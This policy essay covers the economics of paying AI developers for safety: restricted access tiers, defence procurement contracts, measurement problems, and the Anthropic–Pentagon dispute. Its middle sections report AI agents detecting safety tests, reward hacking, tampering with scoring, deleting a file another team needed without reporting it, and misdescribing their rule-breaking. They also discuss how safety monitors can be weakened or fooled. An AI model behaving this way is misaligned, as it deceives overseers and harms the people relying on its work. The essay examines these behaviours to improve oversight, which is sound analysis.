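However, more competitors don't necessarily mean more safety, because they reduce each customer's profits and therefore its target. A provider invests more when it has more customers, because they all pay for the same work. In the example above, going from ten customers to five would cut the provider's level from 6.25 to about 1.6. A tier with a few approved partners therefore gives a developer little reason to do safety work that helps only those partners. Most alignment work probably helps public users too, since restricted and public versions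 such as Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share an underlying model.

Competitive pressure is also likely to be weaker inside a restricted tier. Two approved banks may compete for the same customers, but a defence ministry doesn't lose sales to another ministry with a safer model, so its only reason to want a safer model is the safety itself.

A provider earns more and invests more in safety when it charges a flat subscription instead of a fee per token. Per-token fees, which Anthropic charges for Mythos, make customers use the model less, whereas a subscription leaves their output unchanged. In the ten-customer example, charging by the token would reduce the provider's level of safety by about a third.

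Tsoy also examined minimum standards, assuming perfect enforcement. A standard below what companies would do anyway changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety. In a 2025 model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, by contrast, weak rules can reduce safety. A very strict standard can reduce profits so much that customers stop using the model or the provider leaves the market. Tsoy found that subsidizing the provider might help with the underpayment problem, and the regulator could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

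The model covers frequent, fairly small errors that training data can reduce, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, but excludes catastrophic risk. The theft of an AI model's weights, or an attack that shuts down hospitals, doesn't fit its cost function, and much of the damage would fall on third parties. The main version also assumes a single provider, identical customers and no company that uses AI to drive the others out of business. The model is therefore a better guide to how reliable a bank's assistant will be than to how well a developer will guard a security-grade AI model.

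### Bargaining and conditions of access

A simpler illustration, which isn't Tsoy's, isolates the effect of bargaining power. Suppose that safety of n costs the developer n and creates value of:

100(1 − 1/(1 + n))

The developer keeps a share s of that value, and the buyer gets the rest. (In the discussion of monopsony, s was the buyer's share of purchases, which is a different thing.) One more unit of safety adds about 100/(1 + n)² to the total value. The developer gets s times that and pays 1, so it stops when the two are equal:

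n = 10√s − 1

A developer that keeps all of the product's value spends 9 on safety, while one that keeps a quarter spends 4. A buyer with more bargaining power therefore gets a larger share of the value, but the product is less safe.

The buyer gains most when it leaves the developer about 15% of the value. Below that, the buyer loses more from reduced safety than it gains from its larger share, and at 1% the developer spends nothing on safety. This assumes that the buyer can commit to the split before the developer invests. If the buyer can reopen the terms later, it will be tempted to take more, and a developer that expects this will spend less from the start.

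Suppose the restricted tier admits only developers with a safety level of at least 15. A developer with a quarter of the value would get 23.4 from that level of safety and pay 15 for it, for a net gain of 8.4. If it stayed out and chose a safety level of 4, its net gain would be 16. It complies only if access is worth more than the difference, about 7.6. The last column of the table gives this threshold for other shares.

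| Developer's share of the value | Safety it chooses | Developer's profit | Buyer's gain | Access value needed to accept 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 81 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 6.1 | 36.9 | 42.9 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 | 60 | 7.6 |
| 15% | 2.9 | 8.3 | 63.1 | 9.2 |
| 4% | 1 | 1 | 48 | 12.3 |

The harder the buyer bargains over price, the more valuable access has to be before a developer will meet the requirement. A developer may therefore refuse an agency that wants both a steep discount and a high standard.

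If one unit stands for $20 million a year, the example developer would spend $80 million on safety by choice and $300 million to meet the requirement. Access would have to be worth about $151 million for the developer to comply. Its $2 billion of government revenue would be enough at a 10% profit margin, which gives $200 million, but not at 5%. On the same assumptions, with a 10% margin, a government that threatened only to stop buying could get at most about $350 million of safety spending. If it could also block $20 billion of sales to other customers, the limit would be nearly $2.4 billion. The real limit would be lower because a block would not stop all of those sales.

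The developer and the buyer's joint gain is highest at a safety level of 9, so a requirement of 15 is more than they need for themselves. Access worth only 2.5 would be enough for the developer to meet a requirement of 9. The higher requirement makes sense if outsiders benefit too. If safety also gave outsiders value on the same curve, but with 156 in place of 100, the best level for everyone together would be 15. Officials who set an entry requirement are in effect estimating how much the public gains from safety that no customer pays for.

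### When only some of the work can be measured

The hardest part of the problem is that the buyer can't see all of a developer's safety work, and a single number for safety hides this. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their first example was a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that this worry can justify paying a fixed salary, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

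In a second example, a homeowner hires a contractor and can easily check whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The best contract contains no bonus for finishing on time. Any such bonus would draw all the contractor's effort into speed, and the job is worthless to the homeowner if the contractor completely neglects the unmeasured part. Without a bonus, the contractor will still do a reasonable amount of work.

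That result is extreme because the contractor can move effort freely between tasks. In the more general version, whether to pay a bonus for the measured task depends on the sign of:

B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of the same effort on the unmeasured one, and d is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. A bonus for the measured task is worthwhile if B₁ − dB₂ is positive, though it should be smaller if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. For example, if an hour of extra security work displaces half an hour of alignment work, a bonus for security does more harm than good when an hour of alignment work is worth more than twice as much as an hour of security work.

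Security against theft is easier to measure than alignment. A buyer can check who has access to the weights, hire people to try to break in, and inspect the equipment. These checks miss things, but if an intruder reaches the weights, security has clearly failed. A model that behaves well only when tested, however, can produce the same test results as an aligned one. In December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news page.

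Monitoring figures can also be hard to interpret. In August 2026, Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions by its AI agents, or over 20,000 actions, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people reviewed roughly the 50 most serious. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot of bad behavior. A contract that rewarded a falling rate would give the developer a reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

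Suppose the example developer has 100 safety researchers and engineers, half on security and half on alignment. A restricted tier then imposes a demanding security standard but no alignment requirement. The developer hires 30 more people for security and moves 20 across from alignment. Its total safety staff grows by 30%, but that figure doesn't show that alignment has lost 40% of its people.

The shift could also be smaller, or go the other way. Some security work, such as keeping reliable logs and limiting what AI agents can do on internal systems, also helps alignment researchers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, d is then negative, and paying for security also increases alignment work. If the two teams compete for the same engineers and chips, d is probably positive. The sign may differ between developers, and there is little public evidence either way.

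A developer may also care about alignment for its own reasons, just as a contractor may do decent work without a bonus. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Suppose the developer in the earlier illustration keeps a quarter of the buyer's value and also counts a tenth of the outsiders' gain as its own. It would then choose safety of about 5.4, up from 4. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. A prospectus has to attract investors, so it may understate what the managers would give up for safety.

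Holmstrom and Milgrom offered two remedies besides weaker bonuses. One is to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that rewarding the first kind doesn't pull effort away from the second. The other is to restrict competing activities when the work is hard to measure. A buyer could therefore require a developer to keep a separate alignment team with its own computing budget, and reward only the security team for results. The buyer could verify that the alignment team exists, but would still have trouble judging the quality of its work.

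The same difficulty arises in training AI models. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI training, with the model as the worker and the evaluation as the bonus. A developer under pressure to show better alignment scores might train its model against the tests and end up with one that passes them more often without being better aligned.

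### What developers are known to spend

Public figures on safety spending are scarce, and they mostly describe computing power. The clearest is from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which includes data on how the company allocates its compute. Safety work used about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

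The figure covers one week and excludes the compute that serves customers. It also doesn't measure total safety effort. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A team of interpretability researchers might cost more in salaries than in chips, and guards and locked server rooms use hardly any research compute. If the example developer spent $20 billion a year on research compute, a 6% share would be $1.2 billion, more than half of what the government pays it in total.

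In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If the system covered a quarter of the company's compute, the total bill would rise by 5%, but the 20% figure doesn't show how much is actually covered. It therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI spends more than three times as much on safety as Anthropic. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, so it initially bears the cost itself, like the provider in Tsoy's model.

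OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Such delays can cost a developer a lot without appearing in any safety budget. Constantin traced the decision to the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and to strong results from an unreleased model, so a buyer's demands don't seem to have caused it. Evidently, fear of a serious accident can lead a developer to accept delays for safety even without the incentive of a restricted tier.

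None of these figures is in dollars or separates security, safeguards, alignment and testing. They also don't show how much of the work developers did because of restricted customers. Comparable figures for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't seem to be public. American accounting rules require a listed company to report its total research and development expense, but not a separate amount for safety. Counting published safety papers is a possible substitute, but it favours companies that publish a lot, and most security work should stay unpublished.

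Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the prospectus, so it probably isn't limited by a shortage of cash. Chips and experienced staff are harder to get quickly, which is one reason to look at compute as well as money.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing work and publish how it divides the total. In the paper's made-up example, research on making models more capable takes 66% of compute in normal times and 20% under an agreed slowdown. The paper estimates that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. An error of that size may be small enough to detect a large change in capability research, but it could hide all of a safety share like Anthropic's.

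*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that developers devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure comes from nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs. This is a weak basis, since reactor buildings have little in common with alignment research, and the post itself described the target as a politically achievable middle ground.

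Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimated how far extra safety compute might reduce the catastrophic risks that Tsoy left out. In Gan's model, a developer divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed. Safety research can take compute from customers without changing when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Which option harms customers less depends on how much they would gain once the period of rapid development ends.

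In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These results depend heavily on the assumed payoff from safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan also assumes that a regulator sets the allocation. A developer that chose for itself would bear the full cost of the extra research but could charge its customers for only a small part of the benefit. A restricted tier frees some compute while the public waits for a model, but the developer can use that compute for capability research unless the terms of access prevent it.

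## Writing safety into the contract

A buyer that wants more safety than a developer would otherwise choose has to make the extra work profitable or make skipping it expensive. Economists have studied this problem in defence procurement for decades, because ministries often buy specialised products whose cost and quality they can't easily judge.

Suppose a piece of safety work on a restricted model, such as stronger protection for its weights, costs the developer $100 million and cuts the buyer's expected losses by $250 million. The work would leave the two $150 million better off together, but whether the developer does it depends on how the buyer pays.

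### Fixed prices, repaid costs and withheld payments

Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs, and the supplier keeps whatever it saves. If the contract doesn't mention the safety work, the developer's easiest way to save money is to skip it. That gains the developer $100 million and loses the buyer $250 million. Naming the work in the contract helps only if the buyer can tell whether the developer has done it.

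A cost-reimbursement contract repays the supplier's allowed costs and adds a fee. If the fee is 8% of spending, $100 million of safety work earns the developer $8 million, but spending $200 million on the same protection would earn it $16 million. The buyer would gain from the deal until spending reached about $231 million, so waste could consume most of the gain before the deal looked bad. US law forbids federal agencies to pay a fee set as a percentage of actual costs. They usually fix the fee in dollars at the start, based on the estimated cost, so an overrun earns the supplier nothing extra. But this gives the supplier a reason to inflate the estimate. A contractor that negotiates a cost twice as high earns twice the profit, according to *What profits should we be willing to pay defense firms?* (2019), a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk.

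Many contracts lie between these two. Lecture slides from ISEG, an economics school in Lisbon, describe the whole range with one formula:

payment = a + (1 − b) × C

Here C is the supplier's cost, a is a fixed sum, and b is the share of the cost that the supplier bears. Under a fixed price b is 1, and under full reimbursement it is 0. If b is 0.5, a developer that skips the safety work saves $100 million but receives $50 million less, so it gains only $50 million. Sharing costs therefore reduces the incentive to cut corners, but also the incentive to work efficiently.

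The buyer can also withhold part of the price until the developer passes a later check. Write p for the chance that the buyer detects skipped work, and W for the sum withheld. A developer that skips the work expects to lose p × W, so under a fixed price it does the work if:

p × W ≥ $100 million

At a 40% chance of detection, the buyer has to withhold $250 million.

| Chance of detection | Sum to withhold under a fixed price | Sum to withhold if the buyer repays half the cost |
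|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 20% | $500 million | $250 million |
| 40% | $250 million | $125 million |
| 80% | $125 million | $62.5 million |

How large the penalty must be depends heavily on what triggers it. Suppose the $250 million of expected losses comes from a 5% chance of a theft that would cost $5 billion. A buyer that waits for a theft will catch skipped work at most 5% of the time, so it would have to withhold $2 billion, which is everything the example developer earns from the government in a year. A buyer whose inspections find skipped work 40% of the time would have to withhold an eighth as much.

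Small contracts can't carry much of a penalty. The Pentagon committed about $2 million under its main OpenAI agreement, and withholding all of it could not have motivated more than about $2 million of safety work, even with perfect inspectors. Withholding a larger sum costs the developer interest. At 10%, waiting two years for $250 million costs it about $43 million, which it will try to add to its bid.

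### When only the developer knows the cost

In practice the buyer wouldn't know the $100 million figure. Suppose the work will cost either $100 million or $140 million, the developer knows which, and the buyer thinks the two are equally likely. To be sure of getting the work done at a single fixed price, the buyer would have to offer at least $140 million, which would give a low-cost developer at least $40 million in profit.

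In 1986, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed that a buyer can make up for what it doesn't know by letting the firm choose from a carefully designed menu of contracts (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2014). Here the menu could offer either a fixed $110 million or repayment of costs plus a flat $5 million.

| Developer's cost | Profit at the fixed price | Profit with repaid costs | Its choice | Buyer pays |
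|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $5 million | Fixed price | $110 million |
| $140 million | A loss of $30 million | $5 million | Repaid costs | $145 million |

The buyer now pays $127.5 million on average instead of $140 million, and the low-cost developer still has a reason to cut costs. In a study of local transport contracts in France, Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort noted that simple menus can perform nearly as well as the more complicated contracts that theory recommends.

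The high-cost developer has no reason to cut costs and may add unnecessary expenses. Bougheas and Worrall (2001), in *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies*, found that even the best scheme allows some padding, because doing so lets the buyer pay less to low-cost firms.

The bigger problem for safety is that the menu sorts developers by cost, on the assumption that they would all do the same work. A developer that plans to skip the work has a cost of zero and would accept the $110 million. If the buyer can't inspect the result, it may mistake that developer for an efficient one.

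### When the work keeps changing

Safety requirements go out of date. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, studied a similar problem in private construction. A buyer can pay for a detailed design, which leaves fewer surprises, or save money on the design and deal with problems as they come up. Under a fixed price, the buyer and builder must renegotiate after each surprise, whereas a builder whose costs are reimbursed can make the change and bill the buyer. In the model, reimbursement therefore suits complex projects better. In a 1999 version of the paper, Bajari and Tadelis reached the same conclusion about projects where finishing early is more valuable.

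Changing a contract is expensive even in fairly routine work. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimated in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (2014) that the costs of adapting highway paving contracts made up 7.5–14% of the winning bid. AI models change much faster than roads. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months, and a list of required tests written for Mythos Preview could easily have missed the main risks of Mythos 5.2.

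Suppose the safety work costs $100 million under a fixed-price contract and $115 million under one that reimburses the developer's costs. If each change in the requirements means renegotiating the fixed price, which costs the two sides $5 million in total, the fixed-price contract is cheaper with one or two changes and more expensive with four.

A buyer could set a fixed price for work that changes slowly, such as controlling who can enter the server rooms, and reimburse the cost of testing against new attacks. The developer would then have a reason to bill hours spent on the fixed-price work as testing, so the buyer would need separate accounts for each.

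### Later production as a prize

Defence ministries also reward good work with profits on later production. They often have only one possible supplier for advanced equipment, so they set the price using the supplier's expected costs plus an allowance for profit. In *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy*, Rogerson (1992) argued that this profit has several components, each with its own economic function, and that one of these functions is to reward innovation.

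IDA (2013), the Institute for Defense Analyses, explained how the reward works, drawing on an earlier paper by Rogerson:

1. Companies compete to develop a new system.
2. The winner produces it under a series of fixed-price contracts.
3. The winner cuts its costs below the agreed price and keeps the difference.
4. The government eventually learns the true costs and offers less, but by then it has already negotiated the next contract.

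This delay, called regulatory lag, lets the winner earn more than it could in a competitive market. In a separate paper, IDA stressed that neither side acts improperly. The supplier faced competition only for the development contract, perhaps many years earlier. Companies that expect these profits have a reason to invest in better designs beforehand.

The same could work for safety. Suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of winning a contract that carries $400 million of profit. If the $100 million of safety work would raise a developer's chance to 80%, it is worth $120 million to that developer. The rival, now down to 20%, can get back to 50% by doing the same, so both do the work, and the buyer gets it even from the company it turns down. If the work raised the chance only to 70%, it would be worth $80 million and neither developer would do it. The winner's incentive also ends with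 the award unless the buyer will hold another competition.

Companies also have to guess what the buyer wants. In the 1980s Northrop developed the F-20 Tigershark fighter with its own money, and its spending on the project grew to 12% of sales, while defence companies usually spend about 2% on research and development. According to Acquisition Talk (2021), Northrop bet that the Air Force would value low production and maintenance costs, but the Air Force wanted the best performance at any price and declined to buy the aircraft. A developer that spends heavily on alignment in the hope of winning a defence contract is similarly betting that the buyer will value it.

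### Does defence demand bring out private research?

If companies compete for later production, they should add their own money to government research contracts. Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, tested this with data on 4,520 listed American companies from 1980 to 2015, matched to $5.9 trillion of federal contracts. A promising new technology could raise both government contracts and private research, which would make the contracts look more effective than they are. To reduce this bias, Belenzon and Cioaca predicted each company's contracts from factors outside the company, such as total government purchases from its industry and windfalls in agency budgets. They also examined how contracts shifted after the Cold War.

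An extra $10 million in research contracts led companies to spend $4.7 million more of their own money on research and development. The number of scientific papers they published rose by 3% and the number of renowned scientists they employed rose by 10%, but they didn't obtain more patents. Belenzon and Cioaca attribute the effect to "guaranteed demand", an unwritten promise that the winner of the research stage will get later orders without competition. Those orders were worth competing for, since contractors received an average of $18 million a year in research contracts and $93 million in other contracts. Of the companies that won a research contract, 84% later received a non-competitive order, compared with 35% of companies that never won one. The winners may also have been larger or better connected, however.

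Federal contracts made up 3% of sales on average, close to the example developer's 4%, so a buyer can evidently influence a company's research while providing a small share of its revenue. The effect also appeared in research that companies have trouble profiting from, including papers that rivals cited in their patents. That is encouraging for alignment research, which is hard to profit from because competitors can copy published methods.

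At the same ratio, a $100 million contract for safety research would lead the developer to spend $47 million of its own money. But Belenzon and Cioaca measured research in general, and a developer might respond to the prize by making its models more capable. Better protection against theft would also hardly show up in counts of papers or scientists.

The promise of later orders also has to be credible. The effect weakened as the government separated research contracts from later purchases and, especially after a 1994 law, bought more commercial products. Cost reimbursement is also harder to apply, because restricted models are often closely related to commercial products, whose sellers can avoid certifying their costs to the government. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent 91% of its contract money on research, so it had little ability to promise later orders, unlike the Army, Navy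 and Air Force. A government body that funds safety research but buys no models would have the same problem.

How a buyer describes what it wants also matters. Sabrina Howell and three co-authors compared two types of Air Force competition for small companies, and summarised the results in Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*. Conventional competitions specified the technology, such as a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". Open competitions, introduced in 2018, let companies propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. The researchers compared narrow winners with narrow losers, since the two groups should otherwise be similar.

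| Outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military adoption, measured by later defence contracts outside the programme | Up 11 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | Up 12 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Patenting | Up 9 percentage points | No positive effect |

The increase in military adoption was equal to 69% of the average rate. Conventional awards only made companies more likely to win further awards from the same small-business programme. Open competitions attracted younger companies, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because the difference was also large among the 507 companies that applied to both open and conventional competitions.

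An open competition could help a buyer find safety methods it hasn't thought of. It is a poor way to buy protection the buyer already knows it needs, because companies may prefer to propose something they can also sell elsewhere. None of the three outcomes measures safety, so a faster model could count as a success as easily as a safer one. The companies were also small, and an Air Force award can help a startup impress investors, which Anthropic doesn't need help doing.

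### Choosing between bids

Developers will compete on safety only if it can affect who wins the contract. Suppose developer A bids $500 million without the safety work, developer B bids $600 million with it, and the work would save the buyer $250 million in losses. Choosing B would leave the buyer $150 million better off, but a buyer that takes the lowest acceptable bid will choose A unless it requires the safety work.

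Giving points for safety doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose A, the cheapest bid, gets 100 points for price, and B gets 83.3 because A's price is 83.3% of B's. Inspectors give A 50 points for safety and B 100.

| Weight on safety | A's total | B's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90.0 | 86.7 | A |
| 25% | 87.5 | 87.5 | Tie |
| 30% | 85.0 | 88.3 | B |

Officials could truthfully say that safety counted for a fifth of the score, even though it had no effect on the result. Adding each bidder's expected losses to its price would avoid this, but someone would have to estimate those losses.

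Independent tests can help with that estimate. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table compares the results with the list of eight companies that the Pentagon admitted to its classified networks in May. Nvidia's figure is the range for the test's four open-weight models, which anyone can download. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that one of the four was Nvidia's.

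| Developer | On the May list? | Cheating rates of its public models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Anthropic | No | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Google | Yes | 8.0–19.5% (Gemini 4 models), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Nvidia | Yes | Between 16.6% and 44.1% |
| SpaceX, which makes Grok | Yes | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The Pentagon's list includes the developers with the lowest and highest rates, and leaves out the one with the second-best results. Officials made the agreements seven months before Gray Swan published these figures, so they can't have used them. The tests also cover only public versions of the models. A military version may refuse fewer requests and work with different tools and instructions, so it could cheat more or less often than the model in the table.

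A buyer using such results should avoid giving points for small differences. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, could be much smaller than it looks. Both models are so far from Grok 4.7 that this uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison with it. With a pass mark, the buyer could rely on large gaps like these and ignore most of the noise.

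The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A ministry whose agents read foreign websites might care more about this attack than about cheating. The ministry should also ask who else pays the tester. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

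### How a safety clause fails

Suppose a contract forbids AI agents from deleting files that other teams are using, and requires a report of any breach. In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team still needed, then finished without filing a report. An official who checked the free space and the incident reports would conclude that the developer had met the clause, although a record of the agent's actions would show the breach.

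Asking the model is not a reliable substitute. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, and all five broke the rules. When testers asked them afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute found the cheating by having another AI model read the complete record of each run, including the reasoning. It treats its figures as minimums because this monitor can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, used a similar tool and had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported.

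A buyer can also use such records to calculate how much to withhold. Suppose agents break a rule in 5% of runs if the developer skipped $100 million of safety work, and in 0.8% if it did the work. The buyer checks 50 random runs with a monitor that catches 80% of breaches. Even a developer that did the work can fail this check, so the sum to withhold is $100 million divided by the difference between the chance of failing without the work and the chance of failing with it.

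| Buyer keeps the money if it finds | Chance of failing if the developer skipped the work | Chance of failing if it did the work | Sum to withhold | Careful developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one breach | 87% | 27% | $168 million | $46 million |
| At least two breaches | 60% | 4% | $179 million | $7 million |

The stricter rule needs a slightly smaller penalty, but a careful developer would expect to lose $46 million under it and would raise its price to compensate. Forgiving a single breach is therefore cheaper for the buyer. The buyer should pick the 50 runs from ordinary use after they have taken place, so that the model can't detect that they are a test.

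## Holding on to safeguards when the buyer objects

A safeguard in a contract protects people only while the buyer accepts it. Buyers can demand new terms after a developer has adapted its model to their needs, when the developer has much more to lose by refusing. Economists call it hold-up when one party demands better terms after the other has made an investment it can't easily use elsewhere.

### How sunk costs weaken a developer's position

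In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson described the "fundamental transformation". Before signing a contract, a buyer can choose among many suppliers. Afterwards, the chosen supplier has staff, equipment and knowledge that suit only this buyer, and the buyer has come to rely on them. No contract covers every later event, so the two will eventually have to renegotiate, and each can exploit the other's dependence.

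Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart formally modeled the problem in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). If the contract doesn't cover some use of an asset, the owner decides. Ownership therefore strengthens the owner's position in later bargaining, which makes the owner more willing to invest and the other side less willing.

Suppose a developer spends $180 million adapting a model for a ministry's classified network. The adapted model is worth $300 million to the ministry but only $20 million to anyone else, and the agreed price is $240 million. The contract forbids one kind of use, and the developer would give up $150 million to keep that limit, perhaps because its best researchers would otherwise leave. The ministry then asks the developer to drop the limit.

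| When the ministry makes its demand | What the developer loses by refusing | Does the limit survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the developer has spent anything | $60 million of planned profit | Yes |
| After the developer has spent the $180 million | $220 million, the price minus what the model is worth elsewhere | No |
| After the spending, if the ministry can also cost the developer $1 billion of profit from other customers | $1.22 billion | No |

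The ministry could use the same position to cut the price. If the two split the remaining $280 million gain equally, the developer would get $160 million, less than it spent. A developer that expects this may never start the project, even though it would have left the two with a combined gain of $120 million.

The ministry becomes dependent too. Suppose it would gain $60 million from the first developer's model, before subtracting the cost of the use limit, and $50 million from a rival's model with no limit. At first, the ministry will tolerate a limit that costs it up to $10 million in lost uses. Once it has built the first developer's model into its systems and switching would cost $100 million, it will tolerate a limit that costs it up to $110 million.

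### The two limits Anthropic kept

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, is the best test so far. Most of the facts below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin treated them as undisputed.

In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov under a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the bans, because once a model was on the Pentagon's systems, the company couldn't read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the Pentagon controlled the copy it was using,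 but Anthropic still controlled what went into the next version.

Both sides had made investments that suited this relationship. Anthropic had trained separate models and gone through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, and defence contractors had built Claude into products for the government.

The Pentagon reopened the terms in autumn 2025, when it wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI portal. It asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

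The distrust grew that winter when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

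Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger national security systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the second threat treated the company as essential to national security.

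Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. This matches the last row of the table, because the Pentagon was now threatening Anthropic's sales to other customers as well as its sales to the Pentagon.

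Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had written the memo that justified the designation and described Anthropic as a hostile party. On 5 March (6 March in the appeals court's account), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

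That period ended around 1 September, but the Pentagon was still moving classified work off Claude later that month. The litigation may explain part of the delay, though one would also expect a buyer that had come to depend on the model to move slowly. Anthropic didn't try to profit from this. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took.

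### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and each designation went to a different court. The law firm Jones Walker stressed that neither case is an appeal from the other. One court's ruling for Anthropic therefore didn't stop the other from ruling against the company a month later.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
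|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, as the majority read it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
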